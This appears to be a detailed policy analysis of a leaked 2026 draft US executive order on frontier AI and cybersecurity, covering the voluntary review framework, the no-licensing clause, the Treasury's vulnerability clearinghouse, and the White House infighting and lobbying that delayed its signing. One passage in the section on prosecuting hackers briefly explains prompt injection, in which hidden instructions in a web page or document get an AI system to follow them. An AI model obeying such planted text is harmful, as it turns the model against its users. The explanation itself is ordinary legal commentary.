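Under the draft order, a company could have ignored the voluntary framework and released its model immediately. The draft contained no fine, no ban on release and no duty to give reasons for declining.

The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the signed order does not address the consequences of staying out of the voluntary framework, "formal or otherwise", and that agencies could use the gap to develop incentives for joining. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden also found no penalties, but warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies outside the framework might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early use of federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners.

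Companies could also benefit from joining, Gabrielle Tran suggests in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* (2026), a collection of comments by the think tank's staff. They would gain working relationships with officials and some assurance that their rivals were bearing the same burden, though Tran leaves open whether these benefits would appear.

All of this was a forecast of how agencies would behave. Mitchell reports that some officials had wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, but the leaked draft did not include that condition. It would have been a real penalty for a company with large federal customers that refused review.

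### The no-licensing clause

Section 3 ended with a clause, 3(c), that barred anyone from reading the section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Critics had feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing scheme in practice. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) observe in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the drafters anticipated this objection and answered it in the text.

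People often describe the clause as a ban on licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein themselves write that the order was "explicitly barred from becoming a licensing regime". Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) has the clause shutting out the idea of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them. (The article also has the clause arriving after the May draft, but it is in the leaked text.)

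The clause applies only to "this section", so it limits what Section 3 authorises without banning permit requirements altogether. An agency could not cite Section 3 as authority to require permits, but it would keep any such power it already had under an act of Congress. Section 5 of the draft confirmed this by preserving whatever authority the law had already granted to departments and their heads.

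The government would also have given up very little power by including the disclaimer in Section 3(c), since Section 3 had no statute behind it and could hardly have created a licence anyway. The disclaimer's practical use would have been inside the government, where an agency's lawyers could have cited it if an official had tried to make the framework compulsory on the basis of the order alone.

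The government would still have had other ways to compel developers. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make them report on their models, and the clause would not have affected that act. The clause also would not have clearly ruled out contract terms requiring federal suppliers to submit their models, since a supplier could refuse the contract and still release its model. Trump could also have amended or revoked the order at any time.

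On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order with the same clause, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the administration's actions "a stark contradiction" of the clause. The actions contradicted the impression the clause gave, but they were legally compatible with it, because the power to control exports does not come from Section 3. The clause did not guarantee developers that the government would never hold back a model.

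### Defending the government's networks

Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that most of the draft did not regulate industry. Section 2 consisted of instructions to government agencies, with deadlines of 30 or 60 days. The table shows when each task would have been due if Trump had signed the order on May 21. It also includes the review system from Section 3.

| Task | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
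| Give priority to defending national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | June 20 |
| Give priority to defending the Pentagon's networks | Secretary of war | June 20 |
| Issue directives and guidance on civilian networks | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | June 20 |
| Form the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury secretary | June 20 |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | Office of Management and Budget | June 20 |
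| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | July 20 |
| Develop the classified tests and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | July 20 |

The draft would have required the Pentagon and the committee that sets security rules for intelligence and military systems to take "appropriate and expeditious action", but it did not specify any.

The draft gave CISA the more definite task of issuing Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow. These were the draft's most compulsory measure, and they bind only the government. The directives and any accompanying guidance were meant to speed up the defence of civilian systems and expand federal programmes that improve AI tools for defenders. CISA would also have had to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools. The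 draft's examples were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which lack the security staff of a large bank such as JPMorgan.

Those tools could include covered frontier models "where appropriate". CISA's guidance on access was due after 30 days, but the agencies had 60 days to decide what a covered frontier model was. Under the first directives, a small-town hospital could have been promised help with getting such models before the agencies had decided which models qualified.

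Access would have been only a start, because organizations would still have had to patch their systems. Matthew Ferren, Nguyen's fellow contributor, says school districts and water treatment plants are among those that struggle with patching, and that many of them are more exposed through basic security lapses than through anything an AI model might discover.

The draft offered little money or staff for that work. The budget office was to check whether existing grant programmes had spare funds for applicants developing AI systems that detect vulnerabilities. A water company that needed someone to install patches would not have qualified. The personnel office was to expand routes into government for cybersecurity specialists through the U.S. Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme. That would have replaced only some of the staff the administration had removed. CISA had lost about a third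 of its workforce since Trump's second term began, according to Mitchell, who credits Axios with first reporting the figure.

### The clearinghouse and the Treasury's role in it

The draft order would have created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to deal with the backlog of unpatched flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators.

The clearinghouse's first task would have been to coordinate and "deconflict" the scanning of software. Without coordination, five companies with the same model might scan the same program and send its maintainers the same report five times. The clearinghouse would also have looked for vulnerabilities itself and checked that each one was real. This could have spared maintainers a good deal of work. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology lists the growing volume of "AI slop" bug reports among the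 problems the order could help with. Finally, the clearinghouse would have decided which flaws were most urgent and coordinated the repairs and the distribution of patches. In most cases, the software's maintainers would still have had to write the patches.

Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, traced the idea of the clearinghouse to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The plan had recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks and other financial companies already have a similar body, FS-ISAC, through which they warn each other about threats. Arnold & Porter wondered how the clearinghouse would fit in with it.

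A company that joined might have had to describe a security flaw in its own systems to the government to get help with it. Latham & Watkins found nothing in the signed order to keep that description from becoming public under the Freedom of Information Act, or to stop regulators from using it against the company later. The leaked draft also lacked these protections. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information might have offered some protection, but it had lapsed in 2025, and Congress had renewed it only until September 30, 2026, as Arnold & Porter noted.

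A list of confirmed flaws that nobody has patched yet is also what an attacker would want. Ritika Verma, another of the Institute for Security and Technology's commentators, thinks a clearinghouse could work as an early-warning system if it strictly controls who can see the information and how long the information is kept. The May draft's paragraph on the clearinghouse contained no such controls, and the protections in Section 3 covered the models that developers shared, not vulnerability reports. The affected software runs all over the world, and Fatima Faisal Khan of the same institute criticised the lack of any mechanism for exchanging information with allies.

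The choice of the Treasury to lead it puzzled specialists most. According to Axios, CISA and NIST had usually led the work of reviewing serious vulnerabilities and warning the tech industry about them. A tech industry source asked Axios why the Treasury was involved and what its "substantive expertise in this area" was. Leiserson called the choice "deeply concerning", saying that neither AI nor cybersecurity is a core competency of the department.

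Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, put the question to Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, at a House hearing on June 3. According to FedScoop, Mullin answered that the biggest threats from AI involve financial gain, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is very capable, and that the two departments work closely together, each with its own legal powers. This is a good reason to include the Treasury, which deals with banks all the time, but a weaker one for putting it in charge of a body whose work would also cover hospitals, power companies and the software that everyone uses.

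Two other explanations seem more likely. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the Treasury was chosen because of Bessent's large personal role in AI policy after the announcement of Mythos. Ferren suspects that it was one of the few parts of the government still able to do the job. Both may be true. After a year and a half of cuts at the cybersecurity agencies, a powerful secretary with a working department would have been an attractive choice, whatever the department's usual business. When the White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury shared responsibility for it with CISA and the Pentagon, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

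### Prosecuting hackers who use AI

Section 4 would have directed the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing laws against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. It cited three statutes, on identity fraud, computer fraud and abuse, and wire fraud, and included all other applicable federal criminal laws. It created no new crimes and set no deadline or target.

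The section also mentioned people who use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to obtain data unlawfully and then commit a crime with it. Latham & Watkins thought ordinary companies should take note of this too. A business may send an agent to another company's website to compare prices or place orders, and if the agent does more than it should, the business may be held responsible. The law firm advised companies to limit what their agents can do and keep logs of what they did.

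The old statutes may not fit every new method. Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will later read. The system then follows them, although the attacker never broke into it. A law against unauthorised access to computers fits that case poorly, even if its enforcement is given priority.

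### How earlier accounts differed from the text

Before May 22, the public knew the draft only through anonymous sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on May 20, relied on a readout that a second source had confirmed. It reported that companies would share their models "at least 90 days before public release". The leaked text had "up to" 90 days, which made 90 days the maximum rather than the minimum.

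Politico's *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026), published the next morning, was more accurate. It described a voluntary review up to 90 days ahead, but it too counted from the models' public release. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* was much less accurate. It claimed that developers "could be forced" to hand over their models.

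This last mistake persisted after the leak. In June, The Next Web described the original draft as a "90-day mandatory pre-release review period". Review was voluntary in both the draft and the signed order, so this description made the signed order look like a much bigger retreat than it was.

Some early reports may have accurately described other drafts. The New York Times had reported a range of 14 to 90 days, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). The leaked text has no minimum, but the industry wanted 14 days, so the range may date from when the two sides were still bargaining. Mitchell's sources expected Cairncross's office to write the framework, but the leaked text assigns that work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and lists Cairncross among the people to consult. Mitchell also reports that officials had earlier considered a draft that required companies to give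 the government early access.

An earlier draft of that kind might explain an exchange in the Senate on June 3. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Bessent that the order Trump had just signed was "watered-down", and that a draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary", FedScoop reports. Bessent replied that the only change was a tighter deadline for the clearinghouse, from 90 days to 30. Neither description matches the leaked text, which was already voluntary and already gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse. Bessent probably confused the clearinghouse deadline with the review window, which did shrink from 90 days to 30.

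## The camps in the White House that shaped the draft

The "stronger" draft that Senator Warner remembered probably existed. Between April and May 20, White House officials considered several versions of the order, some of which would have made review mandatory. They also fought over which agency should review the models. Most accounts of these fights come from officials and industry representatives who spoke anonymously, often to complain about a colleague.

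### Who wrote the order

Work on an order began before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the announcement sped it up. Startmag's *How and Why the White House Is Divided on AI*, a detailed retelling of a Politico story from late May, describes a first draft from February that covered security standards for publicly available models, secure development methods, money for defence against AI-enabled attacks, and a larger role for the NSA. In late February and March, Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and Vice President JD Vance received confidential briefings on Mythos and on what the labs were developing internally.

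That month Vance held a call with the heads of the biggest AI companies and told them that the new models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Secretary of State Marco Rubio also joined the call. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) traces the administration's response to this call. The White House chose Cairncross to lead it.

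His office, ONCD, met separately with technology companies and with their trade groups in late April, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). More meetings followed in May. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), also drawing on the Politico story, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on the wording and said what they would not accept, and that ONCD's lawyers asked the industry's representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements.

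Cairncross's office led the drafting. Three US officials told Politico that the office had tried to rush the first version through before several agencies were comfortable with the language. The agencies found parts of it impractical for privacy or legal reasons and resisted so strongly that the draft was "effectively torn up", according to Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort to wrangle hyper-advanced AI* (2026).

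The White House kept the final version to a much smaller group. A source told Politico that the draft skipped the usual round of agency comments. A Washington Post story reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026) names Cairncross, science adviser Michael Kratsios and White House staff secretary Will Scharf among the officials involved in the drafting. Scharf's office would normally check such a text at the end, but here he helped to draft it.

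### The stricter versions

In early May the administration was still considering much stricter options than a voluntary scheme. The New York Times reported on May 4 that a working group of officials and executives might design a formal government review of new models. Some officials wanted a milder system, in which the government would see models first but could not block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On May 5 Politico reported a plan that would require companies to get government approval before releasing a model, according to The Hill's *White House scrambles to tame AI fears* (2026).

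Other proposals would have put pressure on developers through government purchasing. One was the condition on federal contracts, which Mitchell (2026) reported as early as May 7 in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*. Another was a framework ONCD was discussing, in which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state or local governments used them. One of Axios's sources said this framework predated the alarm over Mythos.

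Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went furthest in public toward requiring approval for AI models. On May 6 he said on Fox Business that the White House was studying a process that would require developers to show that their models were safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". Wiles responded the same day in a rare post on X that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers" and that innovators, "not bureaucracy", would lead the effort. Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI models, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

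By May 20, voluntary review was the only option left. One reason, as the reaction to Hassett showed, was that compulsory approval sounded like the Biden-era approach. Even Wiles, who wanted the government to have early access, would not defend compulsory approval. The companies whose cooperation the White House needed had also set limits, and a compulsory order could have been challenged in court.

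Opponents of regulation also worked on the text. A source told Axios that David Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy at the National Economic Council, pushed for the no-licensing clause (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The source also credited Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary and limiting it to advanced models. Axios published this after the June signing, but the May draft already contained all three features. If the source was right, Sacks had won most of what he wanted before he asked Trump to stop the order.

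The signing kept slipping while officials argued. On May 5, people involved in the talks expected an agreement "within weeks at most". Mitchell's sources expected at least one order within two weeks of May 7, or by May 21. By May 13 the disagreements and Trump's trip to China had slowed work on the order, and one industry source thought the White House might wait for the outcome of the summit. On May 20 the White House was still officially calling talk of an order "speculation". When Cai and colleagues wrote two days later that the White House had "again delayed" the order, they were describing a month of missed expectations as well as one cancelled ceremony.

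### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

Officials who agreed that the government should test models disagreed about which agency should do it. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, already had agreements with five developers and was an obvious candidate. ONCD instead proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. One person called the resulting contest between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight", according to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway than Commerce*).

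Commerce officials argued that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself over who gets to regulate AI*. The other side's case was that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have the classified information or advanced hacking expertise of the intelligence agencies, according to Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

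Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted Commerce to have a role too, but said at a May 12 conference that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access to AI models*, 2026).

The prediction that companies would walk away looks doubtful. Industry officials themselves pushed for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews, according to a single anonymous source in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). The developers also kept talking to the White House while the NSA's role grew.

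Commerce, meanwhile, lost influence. Days after CAISI announced its three new testing agreements on May 5, its staff were told to take the page down, with no explanation. The Next Web later described a draft that would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers to report on their most powerful systems. Neither provision is in the leaked text, so The Next Web may have been describing an earlier version. The leaked draft favoured the NSA over CAISI but did not create the new intelligence centre.

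### The three camps

The best-known description of the wider split is *Internal factions in Trump administration clash over AI policy direction*, which Nerozzi and Cai published in Politico a week after the cancellation. Their main sources, two senior White House officials who spoke anonymously, described three camps.

Sacks represented the camp that wanted the least regulation. He feared that rules would slow American companies down and let China overtake them. In April he said of Mythos that people should "take this seriously", according to Fortune (2026), but on his podcast he denied that it was an existential threat, so long as everyone used the new tools to strengthen their defences. In May he told Fox Business that the real problem was foreign models, which he expected to have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. Restricting American labs would do nothing about those.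 This position is compatible with the half of the draft on defending networks, but he objected to government interference in a developer's release of a model.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, and his undersecretary Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, also worried about China, but they wanted stronger barriers around models like Mythos because they feared China would get hold of them and use them for spying or sabotage. One official called the two men "AI hawks who are afraid of it". The other official said Hegseth didn't think the order went far enough.

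Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to agree to give the government a first look at new models. They hoped this would protect infrastructure without a legal mandate, and the May draft followed their approach. Wiles may have been less moderate than her place in the middle camp suggests. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn* quotes an official who told Politico that she was "very much concerned" about Mythos and "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road".

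This account may be too simple. At least one of the two officials was defending the cancelled order, which is easier to defend as a compromise between two extremes. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* also found that the Pentagon had played a secondary role in the drafting, and that Michael mostly cared about early access for the Pentagon itself. Both accounts could be true, since Hegseth could have thought the order weak without trying to rewrite it. The draft also gave the Pentagon much of what Michael reportedly wanted, because the NSA is part of the department.

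People in the same office were sometimes in different camps. Hassett had compared AI models to drugs awaiting approval, while his deputy was working to rule out licensing. Vance had raised the alarm in April, but Semafor later reported that the order's opponents appealed to accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation, and that these included staff in Vance's office and at the National Economic Council. The Commerce Department had its own interest in keeping CAISI's work and does not fit any of the three camps.

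### Bessent's quarrel with Cairncross

Bessent and Cairncross both supported the order but disagreed about who should be in charge and how fast to move. Bessent had been unhappy with the pace from the early stages, according to Cai and colleagues. Politico reported in mid-May that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan had complained to Bessent about the speed of the government's response.

Four US officials and five industry representatives told Politico that Cairncross lacked either the urgency or the expertise for the job. He had been a senior Republican Party official and run a foreign aid agency, and he acknowledged at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in cybersecurity. Both previous Senate-confirmed directors had spent decades in intelligence and digital security. Before some meetings, his office sent companies a list of questions that included "What is the most effective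 role for the government?" At some of the meetings, he gave a short introduction and then handed over to his chief of staff, who also had no background in the field.

Officials accused Cairncross of moving too slowly, but they also accused his office of rushing the order past the agencies. Both criticisms could be true if rushing produced a draft that then had to be replaced. Wiles trusted Cairncross and brought important cyber matters to his office, an advantage his more experienced predecessors lacked. The White House said he was doing "excellent work" and pointed to praise from executives at OpenAI and Microsoft.

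He also had few staff to work with. ONCD had roughly three dozen people, by Politico's count, compared with nearly 100 under Biden. The president's budget provided for 85. Trump had also cut the cyber staff on the National Security Council, and CISA, which would normally have had a central role, had a secondary one in the response to Mythos after its own staff cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

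Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, puts part of the blame on Congress, which created ONCD in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy but gave it few powers of its own. The director depends on the president's confidence and has no legal authority to stop a cabinet secretary with a large department from getting involved in the same subject.

The draft reflects Bessent's advantage. On May 13 members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to Cairncross asking his office to organise a plan for handling the many software flaws that AI was finding. About a week later, the draft gave that task to the Treasury's clearinghouse. It also gave Cairncross only a consulting role in the review framework. As late as May 21, Mitchell's sources still expected his office to write the framework. Those sources may have been misinformed, or Cairncross may have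 lost that task near the end of the drafting.

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, an analysis of the signed order by the Washington think tank CSIS, raises concerns about the consulting roles the order gave to ONCD and other offices with more cyber expertise. The quarrel continued after the signing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that in June Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies still thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

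### How Sacks kept his influence

Sacks had stepped down as AI and crypto czar in late March, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which only gives advice, so he had no department to defend and no role in carrying out an order.

Sacks still had allies in the White House. Axios describes Baasch as the person "carrying the torch" there for Sacks and for Sriram Krishnan, another adviser from Silicon Valley, who was still there in May. The drafters also treated Sacks's agreement as necessary. Kratsios, Scharf and Cairncross briefed him on the order in the week of the planned signing. According to the Washington Post, he told them he could live with it, though he wanted a shorter review window.

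Most important, Sacks could speak to Trump directly. An official with a formal role would normally raise objections with the other offices before the text reached the president. Sacks had taken part in such discussions but could still take objections to Trump afterwards, and the drafters could not hold him to what he had told them.

On May 20, company executives came to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the White House, for two sessions where they could read paper copies of the order. Startmag reports that everyone appeared to agree with it. Sacks raised new concerns that night and phoned Trump the next morning, and Trump called off the signing.

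### Recriminations after May 21

Neither Bessent nor Cairncross had warning that Trump would postpone the order, according to Frazier. The blame began the same day. One person told Axios that the whole thing had been unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted", a dismissive word for people who fear a catastrophe from AI. A government official explained the dispute more generally, saying that "everyone hates each other in the political tech space."

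The officials who spoke to Politico blamed Sacks. One complained that Sacks had supported the group's work and then "just thought better of it". The official insisted that all the companies had agreed to take part and that Trump had only postponed the order. The official said the White House might change a clause or two, or Trump might accept the text once his staff explained it. Sacks wrote on X that Trump understood unnecessary regulation to be "the biggest threat to innovation in America".

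After the Memorial Day weekend in late May, officials reopened the question of whether to keep a 90-day review or drop the voluntary review and sign an order that mainly set up the Treasury's clearinghouse. Dropping the review would have removed the part Sacks opposed and kept Bessent's new role, but the government would not have gotten the early access that Wiles and Bessent wanted.

WIRED reports that Wiles took charge of reviving the order, and that Bessent and Cairncross worked with her despite their quarrel. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mostly stayed out of it, partly because CAISI already gave him early access to new models. Some AI executives told WIRED that they did not know whether there would be a new version or what it would require. Several said their companies might not be ready to share a model 90 days ahead.

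Even if the staff agreed, they still had to persuade Trump, who disliked regulation. "Resolving the infighting only matters if it gets Trump to yes," one official told WIRED. Officials worked through the last weekend of May to prepare for a White House meeting on Monday, June 1, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Wiles and Bessent attended, and Sacks joined by phone.

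## The calls to Trump before the signing was cancelled

Until the morning of May 21, White House officials acted as though Trump would sign the order that afternoon. News outlets agree that David Sacks then helped change the president's mind, but differ on whether Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also spoke to Trump in time to affect the decision.

### From the Tuesday readout to the cancellation

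The White House began sending industry officials details of the order on the night of Tuesday, May 19, four people told Wendler and colleagues. The readout officials saw matched the leaked draft on the NSA's role and the 60-day deadline, Cai and colleagues reported in Politico's article on the cancellation. Companies had commented on earlier wording but had less than two days with this version before the planned signing.

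Sacks had told the drafters who briefed him that week that he could live with the order. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks had taken part in reviewing it and that his colleagues believed he was generally happy with it and would support it. The officials may have overestimated his agreement, since he could tolerate the order without supporting it. He had asked for a shorter window, but the draft that leaked on Friday still said 90 days. Earlier in May, he had also said on his podcast that approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because the companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public, as Pigman (2026) recalls in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

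On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Two sources in NBC News' *Trump scraps signing of landmark executive order regulating AI* say a list of prominent guests began to circulate only on Wednesday afternoon, so some guests had about a day's notice.

That night Sacks began to raise concerns with officials. The senior White House official said one was that the voluntary review might some day become mandatory. Staff had also not settled the text, although the invitations had already gone out. A federal official told the Washington Post, whose story also ran as *Silicon override*, that discussions went on late into Wednesday night and that people still disagreed about how much the order would burden industry.

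At 6:15 on Thursday morning, Politico was still reporting that the order could come that day. Sometime that morning, Sacks called Trump, "unbeknownst to anybody", the White House official said, and "derailed" the order. None of the main accounts gives the time of the call.

The invited companies received notice of the postponement the same morning, according to The Hill's *Trump’s last-minute AI order switch exposes White House divides* (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein say the signing was cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. The White House emailed the guests to apologise for the inconvenience and promised "further details about a future date".

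A reporter for the political news outlet Punchbowl posted the news on X. Trump was holding an unrelated Oval Office event about loosening a federal rule on refrigerants (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026), and reporters there asked him about the news. Politico puts his answer in the morning, while CBS News' *Trump says he's postponing AI executive order* puts it early in the afternoon. It can't have come much later, because Binkley and O'Brien's Associated Press story, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026), is timestamped 1:26 pm.

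### What Trump said about his reasons

"I didn't like certain aspects of it, I postponed it," Trump told the reporters. He thought the order "gets in the way" of America's lead over China and everyone else, and he did not want to harm that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* has the longest version of these remarks, in which Trump says, just before his "blocker" remark, that AI is doing "tremendous good" and bringing in large numbers of jobs. He also said he "didn't like what I was seeing", which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump delays executive order on AI oversight hours before planned signing* (2026) quotes near the top. Burg quotes him describing AI as a contest between the United States and China, with other countries "way, way behind".

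He named no provision in any of these remarks, and CBS News said it was unclear which part of the draft he thought would slow the industry down. He could have been objecting to the 90 days, the NSA's role or the whole idea of a review.

In an interview with Politico on Friday morning, Trump said he had "many" specific concerns about the order (Burns, Miller and Haslett, *Trump had ‘many’ concerns about AI draft policy order*). When the reporters asked whether any technology executives had expressed qualms about it, he answered, "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself." He said he did not want to approve anything "until it's done properly".

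This is the nearest thing to a first-hand account of the lobbying. It supports the claim that people had complained to Trump, who says he also had objections of his own. He had an obvious reason to stress them, because Politico had reported the evening before that his former AI adviser had talked him out of an order his staff had spent weeks on.

Trump's public reason was also very close to what Sacks reportedly told him, but Trump had been saying much the same about AI regulation since he returned to office. Binkley and O'Brien note that anything resembling government screening of commercial models would have been a large shift from his promises to undo Biden's safety rules. Trump already had the argument, though he may have needed Sacks to tell him that it applied to this order.

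### Four accounts of who called

Politico, the Washington Post, Axios and Semafor each reported on the lobbying from their own anonymous sources.

| Account | Who lobbied | When | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, Cai and colleagues | Sacks, with opposition from some other industry leaders | Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning | A senior White House official and two other people; one person on the other leaders |
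| Washington Post, *Silicon override* | Sacks, Musk, Zuckerberg and other industry leaders | Sacks before the decision; Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon | Three people on the warnings to Trump; one on the order of events |
| Axios | Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg | Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | No source given for these times |
| Semafor | Sacks, Musk, Zuckerberg and others | No times given | "People familiar with the matter", number not given |

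Politico has the clearest sourcing. All three of its sources said the plan fell apart after Sacks took his objections directly to Trump. The White House official and one other source said Sacks argued that the companies were already cooperating, and that a federal review before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Only the official mentioned the secret phone call. The timing is unclear, because Politico places Sacks's objections to Trump "in the days before" the planned release in one passage, but in another reports that he started raising concerns on Wednesday night and called on Thursday. He may have spoken to Trump more than once.

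A senior administration official told the Post that Sacks warned the order could delay even small updates to existing models. The officials who had worked on the draft replied that it would not. Sacks also feared that a future administration could abuse the review system, and pointed to Biden's rules as a sign of what might come. The drafters answered that the order would not bind a future president anyway. The Post's sources said Sacks and the technology leaders also warned of de facto licensing, a concern the no-licensing clause was meant to address.

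Axios says that Trump, Sacks and some people in industry discussed the order before the planned signing. One of its sources thought the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", and said that Sacks "hated" the order too. Semafor's sources say instead that Musk, Zuckerberg, Sacks and others persuaded "the White House" by appealing to the accelerationists on its staff. Semafor does not mention a phone call to Trump.

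The four outlets' reports can't be counted as four independent confirmations, because only a few people could have known what Trump said on the phone that morning, and the same person may well have talked to two or three reporters. The White House official who spoke to Politico also had a motive to say that a former colleague had gone behind everyone's back. That account spared the staff from having to explain why they had planned a ceremony for an order the president was not ready to sign.

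Even so, the evidence that Sacks intervened is strong. People who wanted the order blamed him for stopping it, and the Axios source, who called the order unnecessary, agreed that he opposed it. His objections matched what he had been saying in public. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment, and Pigman's story includes denials from the others but none from him. In June, Axios still reported that the cancellation came after Sacks's involvement, adding that Trump "was also not keen" on the order.

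It is harder to know how much difference the call made. "Derailed" was one official's judgement, and that official probably could not have known what Trump would have done without the call.

### The denials from Musk and Meta

The Post reported that last-minute calls with Sacks and industry leaders, including Musk and Zuckerberg, had helped persuade Trump not to sign. "This is false," Musk wrote on X, adding that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta also disputed the report, saying Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the president had dropped the order. Pigman quotes Musk's post and reports Meta's position.

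The Post's own reporting partly supports both denials. Later in the story, one person familiar with the events says that Trump decided to postpone the signing after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, and that he had calls afterward, on Thursday afternoon, with executives including Musk and Zuckerberg. This account fits the denials but not the story's opening, at least if the opening means that the two men changed Trump's mind about the ceremony. The three people cited near the top say that the technology leaders warned Trump about the vetting system, but the story does not attribute to them any claim that Musk's or Zuckerberg's warning came before he decided to postpone.

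The same source says that Trump told his staff after the afternoon calls that the order could not move forward. Trump may therefore have made two decisions on Thursday, one in the morning to postpone the ceremony and another in the afternoon to stop work on the text. Musk and Zuckerberg could have influenced the second without influencing the first. Their denials don't rule this out, because they cover only when the men spoke to Trump and, in Musk's case, what he knew about the order. But the only evidence for the second decision comes from one anonymous source, and the decision cannot have been very firm, because another official told the Post that the order was "not dead" and the staff were working on it again after the holiday weekend.

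Axios conflicts most with the denials, because it reports that Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since Trump had made up his mind by the time the companies got their notice on Thursday morning. A call from Musk late that morning would fit both Axios's account and his denial, and the Post's source would then be wrong only about the afternoon. But if either man spoke to Trump about the order on Wednesday night, his denial is false. Axios does not say when each of the three spoke to Trump, and it had no immediate response from Meta or from Musk's company xAI.

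Musk's claim that he did not know the text is plausible. Frazier and Rozenshtein's list of the companies invited to the ceremony does not include xAI, and the White House had shared the wording with only a small group. But he could have told the president that government vetting of AI is a bad idea without having read the order, and the Post's sources attribute little more than that to him.

Both denials come from interested parties, since Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop advanced models and neither would gain from a reputation for stopping a safety measure with a phone call. But Musk made his denial under his own name, and Trump could contradict his account of their conversation, while his accusers are anonymous. Meta's denial is a company statement about its chief executive, and it addresses only the timing, not whether Zuckerberg opposed the order.

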